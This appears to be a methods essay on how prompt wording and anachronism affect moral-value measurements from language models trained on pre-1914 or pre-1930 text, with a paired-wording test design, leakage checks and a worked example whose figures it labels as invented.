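The form of a prompt can affect a model's answers more than the exact wording does. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) asked a present-day model, Llama-3.3-70B, which of two countries it preferred, using forms such as a news article, a Reddit post and a school essay. Changing the form shifted these preferences far more than rewording the instructions did. A comparison of wordings should therefore use one form throughout, and the researcher can repeat the comparison in a second form.

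Finally, the prompt should not describe the period in hindsight. A newspaper's date line is better than "In 1930, people believed", which is how a later historian would write. In *ChronoCulture* (2026), stating the year did not consistently help six present-day models predict how attitudes in 72 countries had changed between surveys. Their predictions for different years stayed close together even where opinion had moved.

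Three drafts of the question might then look like this:

| Version | Unfinished sentence |
|---|---|
| Period | For a wife to hold a salaried position when her husband is able to maintain her is |
| Neutral | For a married woman to hold a paid post when her husband earns enough for them both is |
| Present-day | For a married woman to be in the professional workforce when the couple could live on her spouse's income is |

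All three describe roughly the same act in the same circumstances, and none contains a verdict. They begin with "For" because Yakura and colleagues found that one sentence on this topic with an "-ing" form as its subject never produced a verdict. The drafts still need checking because "able to maintain her", for instance, may suggest that maintaining a wife is a husband's duty.

Period phrases are slanted too. "The woman question" presents women as a problem to be settled, much as "the Jewish question" did in the prompt for the Polish model. "The double salary" suggests that the couple is taking more than its share. A researcher who used only such phrases could make the period look more hostile to working wives than its writers were. It is safer to take period wordings from both defenders and opponents of wives' employment, and to report the results for each group.

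### Filtering questions and restricting vocabulary

Developers of cutoff models have also had to deal with anachronism, mainly when testing their models and training them to chat. Two of their methods are useful for writing prompts.

Levine and colleagues, who made talkie, removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930 from knowledge tests. This roughly halved the gap between talkie and its modern twin.

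The team suspects that the rest of the gap comes partly from scanning errors and partly from a different mix of subjects in the old text. Present-day phrasing in the remaining questions could also contribute. The team doesn't explain how it decided which questions were anachronistic, so other researchers can't apply the same filter to moral questions.

Luo and colleagues tried filtering and rewording separately on HellaSwag, the test about everyday situations. A keyword filter removed almost half of the 10,042 questions but hardly changed the scores. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.1 to 36.2 percent, and talkie's rose from 49.8 to 51.2 percent, the only significant change among the cutoff models. Rewording the remaining questions in older prose raised TypewriterLM's score more. A filter can remove unsuitable subjects, as it did in talkie's knowledge tests, but it doesn't change the wording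 of the questions it keeps.

Filtering moral questions could also lead a study to underestimate how much morals have changed. The remaining questions are about subjects that people could discuss in both periods, and people in the two periods may agree more on those subjects than they do in general.

The second method, which Luo and colleagues call lexically grounded instruction tuning, restricts the vocabulary of the answers used in chat training. Each answer is based on a passage printed before 1914. A program accepts the answer only if every word in it appears in that passage or on a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", allowing for changed word endings and scanning errors. Numbers must also come from the passage.

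The team kept 1,000 such answers for a small training set. Claude Opus wrote a question to fit each one, and human reviewers checked the questions for later knowledge. Adding the 30 dialogues gave 1,030 examples. For a larger set, the team trained the base model on the 1,000 pairs to write a question for any given answer, then kept 287,860 pairs that a present-day model judged coherent.

The restriction lowered performance only slightly. On 376 requests suitable for an old model, a judge compared each version with GPT-1900, whose chat training used unrestricted answers from a modern model. The judge preferred the version trained on the small set 46.5 percent of the time and the version trained on the large set 42.0 percent of the time. On a test of following exact instructions, neither version differed significantly from GPT-1900.

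An answer can pass the vocabulary check and still contradict the passage. If a passage contains the sentence "A wife ought not to leave her household for wages," an answer that drops the "not" would pass, because all its words are in the passage. A judge or reviewer might notice the reversal. The check also applies only to answers, not to questions. Claude wrote the first thousand questions, and the model learned from those how to write the rest.

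Researchers could apply the method to their own prompts, accepting a prompt about working wives only if its words appeared in a few chosen documents from the 1920s. They could also give TypewriterLM's question-writing model a passage about working wives and see what question it produces. The question might still have some of Claude's habits, but it could suggest wordings that a person living now would not think of. Nobody seems to have tried either idea.

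### A paired-wording test

To find out whether modern wording changes a model's verdict, a researcher has to put the same moral question to the same model in period, neutral and present-day wording. None of these precautions can replace that test, and no one has published such an experiment on a cutoff model.

The period and present-day versions of a prompt each need several paraphrases, because models react to rewording of any kind. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes earlier work in which some paraphrases of political statements reversed a model's answer. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), rewording the instructions to simulated participants changed a model's score by as much as 13.3 percentage points. If each version is tested with only one sentence, a difference of that size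 between them could come from rewording alone, not from the period of the language.

The noise should be measured in percentage points, not as a correlation, because a correlation doesn't detect a uniform shift in answers. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 62 political statements with their answers to paraphrases of them, and found correlations between 0.79 and 0.97. But if a new wording raised approval by ten points on every question, the correlation would still be perfect. A general pull toward present-day views could cause a similar shift.

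A present-day model can write the present-day paraphrases if the request specifies what kind of answer has to follow. For example, in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol was given only the incomplete opening of a survey question, misinterpreted it, and wrote five versions that did not fit the original answer options. The study therefore includes the options in its request and uses a second prompt to check that they still make sense as answers to the paraphrases. Period paraphrases should come from dated documents, since a present-day model may write pastiche.

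The researcher then collects verdicts in two ways. The first is free generation, in which the model completes each sentence many times. Readers who don't know which wording produced each answer sort the answers as approving, disapproving, undecided or off topic. The off-topic category keeps the researcher from mistaking a misunderstood wording for a change of opinion.

In likelihood scoring, the researcher lists approving words such as "right" and "proper", and disapproving words of similar length and style such as "wrong" and "improper". The approval score is then

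*a* = Σ *p*(*w* | stem) for approving words ÷ Σ *p*(*w* | stem) for all listed words

Here *p*(*w* | stem) is the probability that the model continues the unfinished sentence with the word *w*. The researcher should also report the total probability of the listed words. If that total is only 2 percent, the score describes a small and possibly atypical part of the model's behavior.

Spelling and punctuation can distort these probabilities. *Lüshi-1840* measured how much harder accounts of events after 1840 were for its model to predict than accounts of events up to 1820, relative to a modern model. The ratio was 1.38 when the test text followed the spelling and punctuation of the training text, and 1.34 when it didn't. In English, the researcher should choose either "to-day" or "today" and use it in every version.

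Testers should give talkie's modern twin the same sentences. The twin is a base model, so the fair comparison is with talkie's base version. The chat version can be tested separately.

### Checking for leaked text

A leakage probe helps explain any effect that appears. One such probe is History-Event, a set of 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines that Luo and colleagues used to test models' cutoffs. For the recall test, they kept the 1,744 events whose descriptions contained no year and that a present-day Gemini model could date and describe. The table gives the share of events about which each model added correct information.

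| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| talkie, chat | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, chat (small set) | 20.5% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, chat (large set) | 20.3% | 0.6% |

The low figures for later events are weak evidence against leakage in the base models. Talkie's base version added nothing correct about more than 90 percent of the events it could have learned about from its training text, so it would probably also fail to reveal most of what had leaked. The chat versions provide a better test, and one of them still answered that the International Labour Organization was established in 1919, six years after TypewriterLM's cutoff.

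To check for leaked values, a researcher can search the training data, if it is public, for later moral vocabulary such as "sexist" or "gender roles". The search should use words that the builders' cleaning rules did not target. When *Lüshi-1840* searched for the terms its rules removed, most had disappeared, which showed only that the rules had run. Searches for other terms found prefaces from the 1840s in 11 books and, in one medical classic, 2,741 notes by an editor working in 1924.

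If the training data is not public, the researcher could place each version of the moral question before a set of sentences about events after 1930 and measure the probability the model assigns to those sentences. If present-day wording gives more weight to leaked text, the sentences should be more probable after it than after period wording. Sentences about earlier events would be a control, because a change of style at the start of a prompt may affect the probability of any text that follows. Nobody has tested this suggestion.

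### An example with invented numbers

The effect of modern wording on one question is a difference between two approval rates:

effect = approval with present-day wording − approval with period wording

Suppose a researcher writes five paraphrases of each version of the question about wives, and talkie's base version completes each paraphrase 200 times. All the figures below are invented.

| Version | Approval for each of the five paraphrases | Average |
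|---|---|---|
| Period | 14%, 18%, 20%, 16%, 22% | 18% |
| Neutral | 20%, 24%, 18%, 26%, 22% | 22% |
| Present-day | 30%, 41%, 35%, 28%, 46% | 36% |

The effect is 36 − 18, or 18 percentage points. Allowing for variation among the paraphrases within each version, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 9 to 27 points, so ordinary rewording is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

If the researcher had written only one sentence for each version, the result would have depended on which two sentences were used. The results for the fifth period sentence and the fourth present-day one differ by 6 points, while those for the first period sentence and the fifth present-day one differ by 32. Sampling more completions of the same two sentences would only have measured the difference between those two more precisely.

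The neutral version helps show which wording changed the approval rate. Its result is much closer to the period version's, which suggests that the present-day words raised approval. If neutral wording had produced 34 percent, it would be more likely that the period phrases had lowered approval.

Suppose the modern twin approves 70 percent of the time with period wording and 78 percent with present-day wording. Its effect is 8 points, 10 fewer than talkie's 18. This suggests that some of talkie's effect may come from an ordinary difference between the phrases. But the twin is not a perfect control, because web text includes old books, and the period wording may have made the twin answer more like them. Its rates are also closer to 100 percent, which leaves less room for an increase.

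To measure a general pull toward the present, the researcher averages over many questions, including some on which people have become stricter, such as hitting children:

pull = (1/*n*) Σ *s*ᵢ × effectᵢ

where *n* is the number of questions, and *s*ᵢ is +1 if people now approve more of practice *i* than they did then, and −1 if they approve less. Suppose modern wording raises approval of working wives by 18 points and lowers approval of hitting children by 6. The pull is then (18 + 6) ÷ 2, or 12 points. If modern wording had raised approval of both by 12, the pull would be zero, because the wording would only have made the model more approving in general.

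With 30 questions, this design needs 90,000 completions from each model. That is practical, since *LLMs Contain Multitudes* collected 63,000 answers for each of its two wordings.

### What happens to comparisons of old and new values

To detect *value drift*, a gradual change in moral judgments, researchers using cutoff models would compare an old model's verdicts with a new one's. The size of the change they find can depend on the wording of the prompts. In the same invented figures, approval of working wives rises from 36 to 78 percent, or 42 points, when both models get present-day wording. It rises 52 points when both get period wording, and 60 points when each gets the wording of its own time.

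A researcher who uses only present-day questions would report the smallest of the three changes, and a stronger wording effect could make that change almost disappear. None of the three is automatically the right one, because the researcher, like a pollster, must choose between keeping a question's words and keeping its meaning. Reporting all four approval rates is best because it lets readers see how much the result depends on that choice.

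Wording can also create an apparent difference where there is none. Suppose a researcher asks an old and a new model whether "domestic violence" is ever justified. The new model answers that it is not. In older American writing the phrase often meant an uprising within a country, as it does in the Constitution, so the old model might answer that it is justified against a tyrant. The researcher would record a large change in attitudes to wife-beating, even though the old model's answer was about uprisings.

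For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to represent each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first and compared their values using 5,104 questions. They started from Llama 3 and trained it further on old text, so these are not cutoff models. They had GPT-4 remove questions that required knowledge of a particular time, but some of the remaining questions assume a modern setting. One concerns a university student who has missed a graded assignment and could lie about a family tragedy. Another is whether it is more important to be "a team player than to express oneself".

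The team also had a language model translate old English in the training text into modern English. This probably helped the century models understand the questions, but it may have put present-day concepts into the old texts. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models seem limited in their ability to reflect historical trends in values. The questions, the translation and Llama 3's earlier training could all have contributed to this limitation. Asking the fourteenth-century model the team-player question in several wordings would be an easy way to start separating their effects.
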